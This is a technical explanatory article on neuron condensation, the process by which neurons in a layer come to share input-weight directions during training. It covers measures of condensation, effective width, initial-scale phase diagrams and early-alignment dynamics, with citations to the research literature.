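# Neuron condensation: why neurons in a layer come to share the same input weights

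## What neuron condensation is and how it is measured

Neuron condensation occurs when the input weight vectors of many neurons in a layer of an artificial neural network turn during training until they point in only a few shared directions. At the start of training, the weights are random and the vectors point in unrelated directions. Neurons that share a direction respond to the same feature of the input, so a layer of a thousand neurons may end up computing a function that ten could compute.

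Researchers study condensation largely because it may help explain how large networks generalize. These networks often have many more adjustable weights than training examples, so they could fit the examples in many ways, including ways that fail badly on new data. Training still tends to find a solution that works on new data, and one proposed explanation is that this solution is much simpler than the size of the network suggests. In a condensed network, the solution is simpler because most of the neurons are near-copies of one another.

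### The two-layer network

Most of the theory concerns the two-layer network, which has a single hidden layer of m neurons between input and output. For an input vector x it computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

Neuron k multiplies each component of the input by the matching component of its input weights wₖ, sums the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The output weight aₖ scales the result's contribution to the total. Two activation functions recur in this literature, ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a ReLU neuron's contribution is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

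Neurons normally also have a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum before the activation. Appending a 1 to every input turns the bias into one more component of wₖ, and papers on condensation generally count it among the input weights, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues do in *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training*. This matters because neurons with equal weights on x can compute different features if their biases differ. With a one-dimensional input, for example, a ReLU neuron with weight w and bias b has its kink at x = −b/w, so changing b moves the kink.

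Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, typically the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers. Gradient descent changes all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats this thousands of times. Each step can change the length and direction of a neuron's input-weight vector.

### Two definitions and several names

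*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines condensation as the concentration of many neurons' input weights, including biases, around a few directions. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) instead defines it as the tendency of neurons in the same layer to form groups with similar outputs.

For ReLU neurons, a shared direction guarantees proportional outputs. But neurons with proportional outputs can point in different directions, because researchers compare outputs only on actual data. For example, if the border pixels of every image in a dataset are black, two neurons can have very different weights on those pixels and still produce the same output on every image. The overview by Xu and colleagues compares both measures on a small image network trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The network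 had 32 filters, each a vector of nine weights, and they compared the filters by their weights and by their outputs on all 70,000 images. Groups appeared in both comparisons but were more distinct in the outputs. A study that measures outputs may therefore report stronger condensation than one that measures weights in the same network.

Neuron condensation has also gone by other names. In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) described a "quantization effect" in which weight vectors that start very small concentrate at a small number of directions that depend on the training data and not on the size of the network. According to the overview by Xu and colleagues, Brutzkus and Globerson described weight clustering in 2019, a series of papers from that year onwards referred to alignment, and Kumar and Haupt used "directional convergence" in 2024.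 Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) used "condensation" in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*. They modelled their map of training behaviour on the phase diagrams of statistical mechanics and called one region of it the condensed regime.

These names can refer to different moments in training. Maennel and colleagues describe neurons that line up before the loss has fallen much. In the weight-decay paper by Xu and colleagues, the groups tighten long after the network has fitted its data.

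### How neurons merge

Three ReLU neurons with input weights (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0.5, 1) have weight vectors that point in the same direction, because the second is twice the first and the third is half of it. Let their output weights be 3, −1 and 4. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c, the neurons contribute 3, −1 × 2 = −2 and 4 × 0.5 = 2 times ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), which add up to 3 times ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂). One neuron with input weights (1, 2) and output weight 3 can therefore replace all three for every input. At x = (1, 1), the three neurons give 3 × 3 − 1 × 6 + 4 × 1.5 = 9, and the single neuron gives 3 × 3 = 9.

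Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights has the same effect on the function as doubling its output weight, so researchers often combine the two sizes into a single amplitude, the absolute output weight times the length of the input weight vector. The amplitudes in the example are about 6.7, 4.5 and 4.5.

ReLU neurons with opposite directions do not merge in this way. A neuron with input weights (1, 2) is positive only where a neuron with input weights (−1, −2) is zero, and vice versa. Their sum is therefore nonzero on both sides of the kink, while a single ReLU neuron is zero on one whole side. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, which slopes on both sides. Opposite tanh neurons do merge without error if their input weight vectors have equal length. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's input weights and output weight leaves its contribution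 unchanged.

With tanh, however, the length of the weight vector also matters. The ratio of tanh(2z) to tanh(z) is 1.98 at z = 0.1, almost the factor of 2 that a ReLU neuron would give, but it falls to 1.04 at z = 2, where both curves have nearly levelled off. Two tanh neurons whose input weights have the same direction but different lengths are therefore nearly proportional while w·x stays near zero for both, but are clearly different functions over a wider range. If the input weights match in both length and direction, the neurons can be merged exactly for any activation function. *Towards a Mathematical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Zhang, 2025) illustrates condensation with five neurons, two with one weight vector and three with another, which reduce to two neurons with output weights a₁ + a₂ and a₃ + a₄ + a₅.

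### Effective width

The effective width of a layer is the smallest number of neurons with which it could compute the same function. For two-layer tanh networks, the exact effective width is easy to find. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) builds on a theorem Sussmann proved in 1992, that a tanh network can lose a neuron without changing its function only in four cases: a neuron has zero output weight; a neuron has zero weight on the input, so it adds a constant that the output bias can absorb; two neurons have identical input weights and biases; or two neurons have exactly opposite input weights and biases. An algorithm that removes or merges neurons in these cases, then discards any merged neuron whose output weights have cancelled to zero, reaches the minimum width. Because output weights can cancel, the number of groups in a condensed tanh layer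 is an upper limit on its effective width. If the ReLU neurons in the example above had output weights 3, −1 and −2, their sum would be 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and the whole group could be removed.

ReLU networks have one further source of redundancy, the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that, apart from obvious operations such as reordering and rescaling neurons, this identity accounts for every way in which different weights of a two-layer ReLU network can give the same function. In one of the paper's examples, all three neurons of a network can reverse direction at once without changing the function. The three resulting linear terms add up to a constant, and changing the output bias from −6 to −10 compensates for it.

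The identity reduces the number of neurons needed when a layer has condensed onto pairs of opposite directions. Opposite ReLU neurons have their kink along the same line (in higher dimensions, the same hyperplane), and reversing one of them changes the function only by a linear term and a constant. All the neurons on a given line can therefore be turned to the same side and merged into one. The linear terms from the whole layer add up to a single linear term, which two extra neurons can supply. Dereich and Kassing (2021) proved in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* that if the function of a two-layer ReLU network has kinks along n different lines, the smallest network for it has n, n + 1 or n + 2 neurons. With a one-dimensional input, n + 1 always suffice. For example, the absolute value of x has one kink and needs two neurons. A layer that had condensed onto ten directions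 and their ten opposites would need at most twelve neurons, instead of the twenty that simple merging would leave.

All of this assumes exact equality, and trained weights are never exactly equal. The tanh networks that can lose a neuron without changing their output make up a vanishing fraction of all possible weight settings, so in the strict sense the effective width of almost every such network equals its actual width. A useful measure needs a tolerance. Farrugia-Roberts uses the smallest effective width among all networks whose weights each differ from the given ones by at most ε. Deciding whether this number lies below a given value is NP-complete, so no fast general method exists for computing it exactly unless P = NP. A simple procedure gives an upper bound. It goes through the neurons one by one and puts each into the first group whose founding member lies within ε, or starts a new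 group if there is none. Any reported number of groups in a trained network also depends on a threshold and a clustering method, so two papers can report different numbers for the same weights.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which the function computed by each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights up to the familiar symmetries, but the function computed by the whole network does not determine all the weights up to those symmetries. Merging neurons within single layers therefore may not remove all the redundancy in a deep network.

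### Neurons that move and neurons that stay put

Condensation can happen only if training substantially changes the direction of the input weights, and in some networks training barely changes these weights. In a very wide network whose initial weights are large enough, each weight has to change only slightly for the outputs to fit the data. The network then behaves like its first-order approximation around the initial weights. In effect, it has a large, fixed set of random features, and training adjusts how much each one contributes to the output. Researchers call this the linear or lazy regime. In the opposite case, called feature learning, the input weights change a lot and so do the features. For example, when a ReLU network with one input trains in the linear regime, its slopes adjust while its kinks stay near their random starting positions, whereas under feature learning the kinks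 move.

Luo and colleagues distinguish two training regimes by a relative distance, the length of the total change in all input weights divided by the length of the initial input weights. If its maximum over training tends to zero as the network gets wider, training is in the linear regime. If it tends to infinity, training is in what they call the condensed regime. The distance does not measure grouping, since every neuron's weights could change a lot and still end up pointing in different directions. For two-layer ReLU networks, they proved where the distance vanishes and where it diverges. In experiments, they observed that the neurons gather into groups where it diverges.

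In a two-layer network, a ReLU neuron also keeps its random initial direction permanently if w·x is negative for every training example. The neuron then outputs zero on all of them, so a small change in its weights has no effect on the loss and its gradient is zero. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, does not change the neuron's direction either. The weight-decay paper by Xu and colleagues shows that the neuron's amplitude decays exponentially while its direction stays fixed. With one input, a weight and a bias of the same random spread, and training points that run from −1 to 1, a quarter of all possible directions give a neuron that is inactive on every point.

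Inactive neurons make it harder to count a layer's effective width. They remain scattered over their initial directions however tightly the active neurons gather, so the overview by Xu and colleagues draws them in grey to set them apart. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is what the layer computes on the training data, but they may still contribute on other inputs. For example, the neuron ReLU(x − 2) is zero for every x between −1 and 1 but equals 1 at x = 3. A layer can therefore have a larger effective width over all possible inputs than on its training data, and the exact results of Farrugia-Roberts and of Dereich and Kassing concern all inputs. When the initial weights are very small, the difference matters little near the data, because an inactive neuron keeps its tiny initial amplitude.

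### Measures of condensation

The most direct way to measure condensation is to plot the neurons. With a one-dimensional input, a neuron's weight and bias form a vector in the plane, and one angle describes its direction. Luo and colleagues draw a dot for each neuron, with its angle on the horizontal axis and its amplitude on the vertical axis. Random initial weights give a cloud across all angles, and a condensed layer gives a few narrow columns. The amplitude shows which neurons contribute almost nothing and can be disregarded (in this paper, "active" means that a neuron has a significant amplitude, not that it is non-zero on some training example). Amplitude ignores the sign of the output weight, so the neurons in a tall column may largely cancel each other out. The overview by Xu and colleagues plots only the length of the input weights, so the height of a dot there does not give the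 neuron's contribution to the output.

A single angle cannot describe a neuron's direction when the input has many components. On MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, Luo and colleagues project every neuron's direction onto one fixed reference direction and plot the neuron's amplitude against this projection. If the neurons have condensed, their projections must bunch together, but bunching does not prove condensation because very different directions can have the same projection. In 784 dimensions, the projection of a random direction has a typical size of 1/28, or about 0.036. Even untrained neurons therefore bunch around zero, so the plot is informative only when compared with the one from the start of training.

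Most papers on larger networks use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for equal directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers compute it for every pair of neurons and plot the results as a heatmap, in which groups appear as solid blocks if their members are listed next to each other. It works for weights and outputs of any dimension. Because it ignores length, a neuron with negligible weights takes up as much of the heatmap as a dominant one, and two tanh neurons with a cosine similarity of 1 cannot always be merged.

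The significance of a given cosine also depends on the dimension of the vectors. Two random vectors with d components typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is a third for filters with nine weights and 0.036 for vectors with 784. Whether the bias is included in the vector can matter even more. If the input is one-dimensional and the bias is left out, each neuron has a single weight, so every cosine is 1 or −1 and even an untrained network looks perfectly condensed.

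The weight-decay paper by Xu and colleagues uses a group's angular diameter, the largest angle between any two of its members, because this quantity suits proofs. It defines a group as condensing if its angular diameter tends to zero as training continues indefinitely. This definition is precise, but it applies to a group that someone has already chosen. It doesn't measure how many groups there are or how much of the layer lies outside them, and a single outlying neuron can keep the diameter large even when all the other members coincide.

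Some studies summarise the whole layer in one number, the stable rank of the matrix whose rows are the neurons' input weights. It equals the sum of the squares of all entries divided by the square of the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the three neurons at (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0.5, 1), the stable rank is 1. Stable rank takes little computation even for very large matrices and requires no threshold, but it can be low without any condensation. For example, the neurons in a layer with one input and a bias might have weight vectors of equal length that point in evenly spaced directions around the full circle. No two of them share a direction, yet the stable rank is 2 because the vectors have only two components. Stable rank also does not distinguish between opposite directions, so ReLU neurons at (1, 2) and (−1, −2) have a stable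 rank of 1 but an effective width of 2.

### Low rank and neural collapse

Condensation is a stronger property than low matrix rank, as the circle of neurons illustrates. A weight matrix has low rank if its rows lie in a subspace of few dimensions, while condensation requires them to lie near a few rays. If all the neurons of a layer sit on five rays, the rank is at most five. But rows in a two-dimensional plane can point in any number of directions, and each direction can give a ReLU neuron its own kink. The two properties have the same consequence for width only without an activation function. Farrugia-Roberts notes that the smallest number of hidden neurons in a purely linear network without biases is the rank of the linear map it computes. With a nonlinear activation, the minimum can exceed both the number of inputs and the number of outputs.

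Neural collapse sounds similar to condensation, but it concerns examples rather than neurons. Late in training, a network that sorts examples into classes can come to produce almost the same hidden-layer response to every member of a class. In a table with one row for each example and one column for each neuron, neural collapse makes rows of the same class equal, while condensation by output makes columns proportional. Suppose that every picture of a cat produces the values (1, 0, 2) in a layer of three neurons and every picture of a dog produces (0, 3, 1). The classes have collapsed completely, but the neurons have not condensed, because no two columns are proportional. Neurons can also condense without collapse, as when one neuron always gives twice the output of another but every picture produces a different pair of values. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction in their weight-decay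 paper. Other researchers have connected weight decay with neural collapse and with low-rank weights, but neither finding establishes whether the directions of individual neurons align.

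## Experiments on small networks, and the map of initial weight scales

Luo and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 1,000 ReLU neurons on only four training points. Because the network had a single input, they could plot every neuron's direction and amplitude before and after training. They repeated the training from different initial weight scales, which they label with an exponent γ (defined below). With a larger γ, each neuron contributes less to the output at the start of training.

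At γ = 0.5 the neurons hardly moved. The plot after training looked much like the initial random cloud, and the fitted curve was jagged. At γ = 1.75 the neurons with significant amplitude ended up at a few orientations, and the curve consisted of straight segments. A ReLU neuron's direction fixes the position of its kink, so a layer with few directions can only produce a curve with few kinks. Joining four points with straight lines takes just two kinks between the outermost points.

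Both runs used the same data, width and architecture, so the difference came from the initial scale. But four points are easy to fit, because they barely constrain the curve between them and a handful of neurons is enough. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many groups would remain on a harder task.

### The number of groups during training

One might expect condensation to be a slow merging, in which a hundred scattered directions become fifty, then twenty, then five. The overview by Xu and colleagues reports a different order of events. They trained a two-layer network of 100 ReLU neurons on evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with the target

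f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(2(x + 0.3)) − ReLU(1.5(x − 0.4)) + ReLU(0.5(x − 0.8)).

This function is flat up to x = −0.3, then rises with slope 2. The slope drops to 1 at x = 0 and to −0.5 at x = 0.4, and the function is flat again from x = 0.8. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 1/m², which is 0.0001 for m = 100. The neurons that were active on the data first gathered at a few isolated orientations, and the number of orientations grew during training. According to the overview, the number of groups in a layer usually rises steadily during training, and the network's function becomes more complex with it. Boursier and Flammarion saw a similar process with another piecewise linear target.

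In this run, a network that started with one or two groups had to add more or stop improving, because a layer needs at least four groups to reproduce a function with four kinks. (Why a group splits is related to the solutions that a wide network inherits from narrower ones.) The target also limits how many groups are useful, since four neurons can represent it exactly. The final number of groups therefore depends partly on the chosen target, and real data have no such known limit.

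The overview's experiment with 1,000 tanh neurons used an even simpler target, tanh(x) itself, which one neuron can compute. The training points ran from −15 to 15. By the time training converged, the neurons had condensed onto a pair of opposite directions, and smaller initial weights brought them closer to these directions. In a tanh layer, opposite directions don't indicate extra complexity. Condensation changed gradually with the initial scale, with no sudden jump from scattered to grouped neurons.

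### The staircase in effective rank

Yang, Zhao and Zhu (2024) also found stepwise growth, using a different measure, in *ε-rank and the Staircase Phenomenon*. They treat each neuron in the last hidden layer as a function of the input and ask how many of these functions are independent. For neurons with outputs φ₁(x), …, φₙ(x), they compute the n-by-n Gram matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the integral of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the input range. The ε-rank is the number of eigenvalues of this matrix above a tolerance ε. If 50 neurons had condensed perfectly into three groups, with proportional outputs within each group, at most three eigenvalues would be nonzero, so the ε-rank could not exceed 3.

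They trained networks with two or four hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons on the target cos x + cos 2x + cos 30x. The loss stayed on plateaus for thousands of steps while the ε-rank did not change, and it fell quickly when the ε-rank rose. The same pattern appeared with ReLU, tanh and two other activation functions, in networks trained to solve a differential equation, and on MNIST. *Structured First-Layer Initialization Pre-Training Techniques to Accelerate Training Process Based on ε-Rank* (2025) also shows this pattern for the target sin 20x.

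A theorem by Yang and colleagues explains why the loss cannot fall far until the rank rises. If a layer of n neurons has ε-rank p and the squares of its output weights sum to at most C, then p of these neurons, with new output weights, can reproduce the network's output with a squared error of at most C(p + 1)(n − p)²ε. For example, with n = 50, p = 10, C = 1 and ε = 0.000001, the error is at most 0.018. A network with low ε-rank p, however wide it is, therefore cannot do much better than the best network with p neurons in its last hidden layer. High rank is necessary but not sufficient for a low loss. In the network with four layers of 25 neurons, the loss dropped sharply once more after the rank had reached its maximum, and the paper does not explain this drop.

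In their overview, Xu and colleagues link the staircase to condensation, arguing that as neurons split into more groups, the layer gains independent functions and its rank rises. That seems right for a condensed layer, but the rank can also rise without any groups. Yang and colleagues used standard initial weights, and the ε-rank was low from the start, when the directions were still random. This is possible because many functions on a short interval can be almost dependent even though no two of them are proportional. In three of their four networks on the cosine target, the neurons ended up fully independent, so one could not shrink those layers by merging neurons. The staircase is therefore good evidence that networks gain complexity in steps, but weak evidence that neurons gather into groups. Xu and colleagues also point out that Yang and colleagues did not consider the scale of the initial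 weights, on which condensation depends.

They also treat low rank as an obstacle. To address it, they prepare the first hidden layer before training so that its neurons start out diverse. In their experiments, this shortened training and improved accuracy.

### Reducing the initial scales to two numbers

The scale of the initial weights is not a single setting. A researcher can choose one scale for the input weights and another for the output weights, and can also divide the whole output by a constant. Luo and colleagues worked out which combinations of these choices matter. Their network is

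f(x) = (1/α)[a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)],

where α is the constant, σ is ReLU, the initial output weights have standard deviation β₁ and the initial input weights have standard deviation β₂.

To compare networks with different scales, they express every weight in units of its initial standard deviation: aₖ = β₁āₖ and wₖ = β₂w̄ₖ. The new variables āₖ and w̄ₖ start at ordinary size in every network. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, the factor β₂ moves outside the activation function, which gives

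f(x) = κ[ā₁σ(w̄₁·x) + … + āₘσ(w̄ₘ·x)], with κ = β₁β₂/α.

So κ is the size of a single neuron's initial contribution to the output.

The rescaling also changes how fast the weights move. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss. Let eᵢ be the network's error on example i. In the new variables, the rates are

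dāₖ/dt = −(1/α)(β₂/β₁) × the average of eᵢσ(w̄ₖ·xᵢ),

dw̄ₖ/dt = −(1/α)(β₁/β₂) × the average of eᵢāₖσ′(w̄ₖ·xᵢ)xᵢ.

Both rates contain the factor 1/α, which affects the speed of training but not the path of the weights, so rescaling time removes it. The remaining factor is the ratio κ′ = β₁/β₂, which multiplies the rate for the input weights and divides the rate for the output weights. If κ′ is small, the output weights start small compared with the input weights and change much faster relative to their size.

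Two networks of equal width with the same κ and κ′ therefore train in the same way, apart from speed. For example, multiplying both standard deviations by 10 and α by 100 leaves κ and κ′ unchanged, so it does not affect whether the neurons condense.

The last step is to let the width m grow. Common initialisation schemes shrink the weights as some power of the width, so Luo and colleagues write κ as roughly m^(−γ) and κ′ as roughly m^(−γ′). More exactly, γ is the limit of −log κ / log m as m goes to infinity, and γ′ is the same limit for κ′. These exponents are the coordinates of their phase diagram. With 10,000 neurons, κ = 0.01 corresponds to γ = 0.5 and κ = 0.0001 to γ = 1. Because the limit ignores constant factors, the exponents strictly describe a rule for choosing the scale at every width, and a single trained network with a definite κ can be placed on the map only approximately.

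### The boundary between the regimes

A rough calculation shows why training should behave differently above and below γ = 1. To fit the data, the network has to change its output by an amount of order 1. If every neuron changes its rescaled weights by a small fraction δ in a helpful direction, the m changes add up to about mκδ, or m^(1−γ)δ, so δ must be about m^(γ−1). With 10,000 neurons and γ = 0.5, a change of about 1% per neuron is enough. When γ is above 1, small changes are not enough at large widths, and some weights have to grow far beyond their initial size.

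The input weights don't have to grow, however. If the output weights start out much smaller, they can grow while the input weights stay almost unchanged. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates that in this case, for n examples and α = 1, the relative change in the input weights is at most of order √n/(mβ₂²). This change vanishes at large width if β₂ shrinks more slowly than 1/√m, which in the coordinates of the map means that γ′ is larger than γ − 1.

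The two theorems of Luo and colleagues confirm these boundaries. Both concern the relative distance that the input weights travel during training, and both hold with high probability over the random initial weights:

- If γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, the largest relative distance at any time in training tends to zero as the width goes to infinity. This is the linear regime.
- If γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, the largest relative distance tends to infinity. This is the condensed regime.

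The theorem for the condensed regime assumes that training reaches a low loss. Some such assumption is natural, since a network stuck near its tiny initial weights would not have moved far. But the theorem therefore does not prove that training from tiny weights succeeds.

For a network without an extra scaling factor (α = 1), the condensed regime requires the product of the standard deviations, β₁β₂, to shrink faster than 1/m and β₂ to shrink faster than 1/√m. If β₂, the standard deviation of the input weights, stays fixed as the network widens, then γ′ equals γ, which is larger than γ − 1, so the network remains in the linear regime however small its output weights are. The output weights may then change by a huge factor while the kinks stay in place.

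A critical line separates the two regimes. Luo and colleagues found that the relative distance neither vanishes nor diverges on this line, which follows γ = 1 for γ′ ≤ 0 and γ′ = γ − 1 for γ′ > 0.

### Where common initialisation schemes lie

Much of the theory of wide networks uses one of two scalings. In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) scaling, all weights start with standard deviation 1 and the output is divided by √m. The mean-field scaling divides it by m instead, so that the output is an average over neurons. Practitioners more often use the He and Xavier schemes, which come built into software such as PyTorch and set the standard deviations from the number of inputs and outputs of each layer. With d inputs and one output, the four schemes have these coordinates:

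| Scheme | α | Output weights (β₁) | Input weights (β₂) | γ | γ′ | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | √m | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | linear regime |
| He | 1 | √(2/m) | √(2/d) | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear regime |
| Xavier | 1 | √(2/(m + 1)) | √(2/(m + d)) | 1 | 0 | critical line |
| Mean-field | m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | critical line |

Xavier and mean-field initialization are at the same point on the map, the corner where the critical line turns, although their weights have very different sizes. He and Xavier initialization look alike in practice but are at different points, because He initialization sets the scale of the input weights from d alone and so doesn't shrink them as the layer gets wider.

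None of the four lies inside the condensed regime. For two-layer networks, the theorems show that the input weights move strongly at initial scales smaller than the usual ones, and the experiments with the clearest groups start from unusually small weights. These results are therefore limited evidence about networks trained with standard settings. Those networks could still condense, since the map describes infinitely wide two-layer networks under plain gradient flow, and real training differs in width, depth and method.

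### Two meanings of gamma

Many papers on condensation, including the overview by Xu and colleagues, also use gamma for the exponent in m^(−gamma), the standard deviation of every initial weight, and call it the initialisation rate or scaling exponent. Here, g denotes that exponent to distinguish it from γ. If both layers of a two-layer network have standard deviation m^(−g) and there is no extra scaling factor, then κ = m^(−g) × m^(−g) = m^(−2g) and κ′ = 1, so γ = 2g and γ′ = 0. The boundary at γ = 1 corresponds to g = 1/2, with the condensed regime above it and the linear regime below.

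By this conversion, the overview's 100-neuron ReLU network, which started with g = 2, had γ = 4, deep inside the condensed regime. In Luo and colleagues' four-point experiment, the run at γ = 1.75 corresponds to g = 0.875 if both layers have the same scale and α = 1. With 1,000 neurons, the initial weights would then have a standard deviation of about 0.0024, compared with about 0.18 at γ = 0.5.

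The overview assigns an exponent of g = 1/2 to both the He and Xavier schemes, but it measures the exponent against each layer's number of inputs, or the average of its inputs and outputs, rather than the hidden layer's width m. In a two-layer network with a fixed number of inputs, only the Xavier scheme gives both layers a standard deviation that falls as m^(−1/2). The He scheme therefore lies in the linear regime despite having the same nominal exponent.

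The overview concludes from the map that anyone who widens a network should hold the exponent g fixed, not the standard deviation of the initial weights. Suppose that all weights start with a standard deviation of 0.01. This corresponds to g = 1 at width 100, in the condensed regime, to g = 1/2 at width 10,000, on the critical line, and to g = 1/3 at width 1,000,000, in the linear regime. A researcher who used the same standard deviation at every width could conclude that wide networks do not condense, when the change came from the relative scale of the weights.

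### From movement to grouping

The theorems of Luo and colleagues cover only how far the weights move, and large movement alone does not imply grouping. Their evidence for grouping is experimental. They plotted the neurons at widths of up to a million and also trained networks on MNIST, and the groups appeared where the theorem predicts large movement. The map is therefore a useful guide to where condensation occurs, but finite-width experiments cannot establish that the groups become perfectly sharp in the infinite-width limit or that every dataset produces them.

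Chen and colleagues closed part of this gap for smooth activation functions, such as tanh, that pass through zero with a non-zero slope. They proved that in the same region, where γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, the relative distance diverges and the input weights line up with a single axis during an early period of training. This axis lies along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its target value. The neurons turn towards it because the errors barely change while the weights are small. The theorem requires the sum to be non-zero.

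Alignment here means the share of the layer's total weight length that lies along the axis, and this share tends to 1 as the width grows. The measure counts both directions along the axis, so the neurons may form two opposite groups. It also gives long weight vectors more influence than short ones, and a small fraction of neurons could point elsewhere without affecting the limit.

Chen and colleagues also tested how long the alignment takes, in tanh networks with 50,000 to 1.6 million neurons. When both layers started at the same scale (γ′ = 0), the time until the alignment peaked grew in proportion to the logarithm of the width. When the input weights started out smaller than the output weights (γ′ = −0.4), the time followed a power of the width. Both results matched their theory. These are strong tests because the theory had to predict how the time depends on width, as well as the presence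 of groups.

The result covers only the start of training and grouping along one axis, whereas the ReLU runs described above ended with several groups. A proof that a layer stays grouped while it learns a complicated function would have to follow the neurons after the errors begin to change, when the simplified equations behind Chen and colleagues' theorem no longer apply. Their theorem for the linear regime requires an activation function whose slope at large negative inputs differs from its slope at large positive inputs. This excludes tanh, whose slope tends to zero in both directions.

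### Networks with two hidden layers

A network with two hidden layers may have one regime or several. In *Empirical Phase Diagram for Three-layer Neural Networks with Infinite Width*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied ReLU networks with two equally wide hidden layers and an output layer. They repeated the rescaling and again needed only two exponents, after assuming that the standard deviations of the weights into the second hidden layer and the output weights have a fixed ratio. γ₃ describes the product of the three layers' scales, divided by any extra scaling factor. γ₂ describes the ratio of the output weights' scale to the first layer's scale.

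With four training points and 10,000 neurons per layer, the first hidden layer behaved much like the hidden layer of a two-layer network. At γ₂ = 0 and γ₃ = 1, its weights barely moved and the fitted curve was jagged. At γ₃ = 2, the neurons with significant amplitude condensed at a few orientations and the curve became piecewise linear. At γ₃ = 1.5, which corresponds to the Xavier scheme, the weights showed an intermediate pattern and the curve was smooth.

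The second hidden layer has 10,000 inputs from the first, so the researchers compared its neurons by cosine similarity. They used only the half of the neurons with the longest weight vectors, because inactive ReLU neurons keep their random initial directions. With γ₂ fixed at 0.5, the neurons had almost no similarity at γ₃ = 2.2, but most pointed in nearly the same direction at γ₃ = 2.8.

To locate the boundaries, they trained networks with between 100 and 10,000 neurons per layer and measured how the relative change in each layer's weights varied with width. On a log-log plot, a falling line indicates the linear regime and a rising line the condensed regime. At γ₂ = 0 and γ₃ = 1.1, the slopes were about −0.41 for the first hidden layer and −0.93 for the second, so both layers were in the linear regime. At γ₂ = 0.7 and γ₃ = 2.5, the slopes were about −0.32 and +0.02, which means that making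 the network ten times wider would roughly halve the relative change in the first layer but increase it by about 6% in the second. At each point, they tried three combinations of individual scales and the slopes hardly differed, which supports the claim that the regime depends on those scales only through the two exponents.

Layers of the same network can therefore be in different regimes, with the first acting as a nearly fixed set of random features while the second learns. In this example the second layer is only just past the boundary, with a slope of 0.02. It makes sense for the layers to have separate boundaries, because a neuron in the second hidden layer has as many input weights as the first layer has neurons. For the same standard deviation, its initial weight vector therefore has a much larger norm and must move further for the same relative change.

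Condensation in a deep network therefore has to be measured in each layer separately. A heatmap of the first layer might show no groups even if the second layer has condensed.

Zhou and colleagues found similar boundaries on MNIST, and the average similarity between second-layer neurons was highest in the region where the slopes indicated the condensed regime. They did not prove these results. They interpolated points from the measured slopes and drew straight lines through them as conjectured boundaries. At moderate widths, the transition between the regimes was gradual.

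## Proofs about the first phase of training

Most proofs that neurons gather into groups, rather than just move far from their initial weights, concern the start of training from very small weights. The network's output is then close to zero on every example, so its errors hardly change and the training equations are simple enough to analyse. During this phase, called early alignment, the neurons' input weights turn towards a few directions while they are still small and the loss has barely fallen.

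Maennel and colleagues observed this phase in networks with one input. They trained about 200 ReLU neurons on five points, x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with target values 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Every run started from the same random weights, multiplied by a factor λ that they varied between runs. As λ fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the fitted curve became simpler, and at 0.1 or below its pieces looked straight. The kinks moved and lined up with one another while the loss stayed almost constant, and the loss fell only afterwards.

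### Why ReLU neurons turn before they grow

Take one ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weight a, in a two-layer network trained on n examples. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be the amount by which the output on example i is too low. For half the mean squared error and α = 1, the gradient-flow rates given earlier become, in the original weights,

dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w·D,

where D is 1/n times the sum of rᵢxᵢ over the examples on which the neuron is active (w·xᵢ > 0).

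When all weights are tiny, f(xᵢ) is close to 0 and rᵢ is close to yᵢ. D then depends only on the data and on which examples activate the neuron, so we can write it as D(w). Two neurons active on the same examples therefore have the same D(w).

The ratio v = w/a shows how fast the neuron turns. Its rate of change follows from the two equations above:

dv/dt = D(w) − (v·D(w))v.

The relative growth rate of the output weight, (da/dt)/a, is v·D(w). Neither expression contains the overall size of the weights, so shrinking all the initial weights a thousandfold does not slow the turning. It does delay the point when the neuron noticeably affects the network's output. A neuron that starts at a millionth of its final size has to grow a millionfold. Because it grows exponentially, this takes a time proportional to log(1,000,000), and its direction has usually settled long before then.

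Gradient flow also keeps a² − |w|² constant, because a² and |w|² both change at the rate 2a(w·D). So if the output weight a is at least as large in absolute value as the length of w at the start, it remains so and never changes sign.

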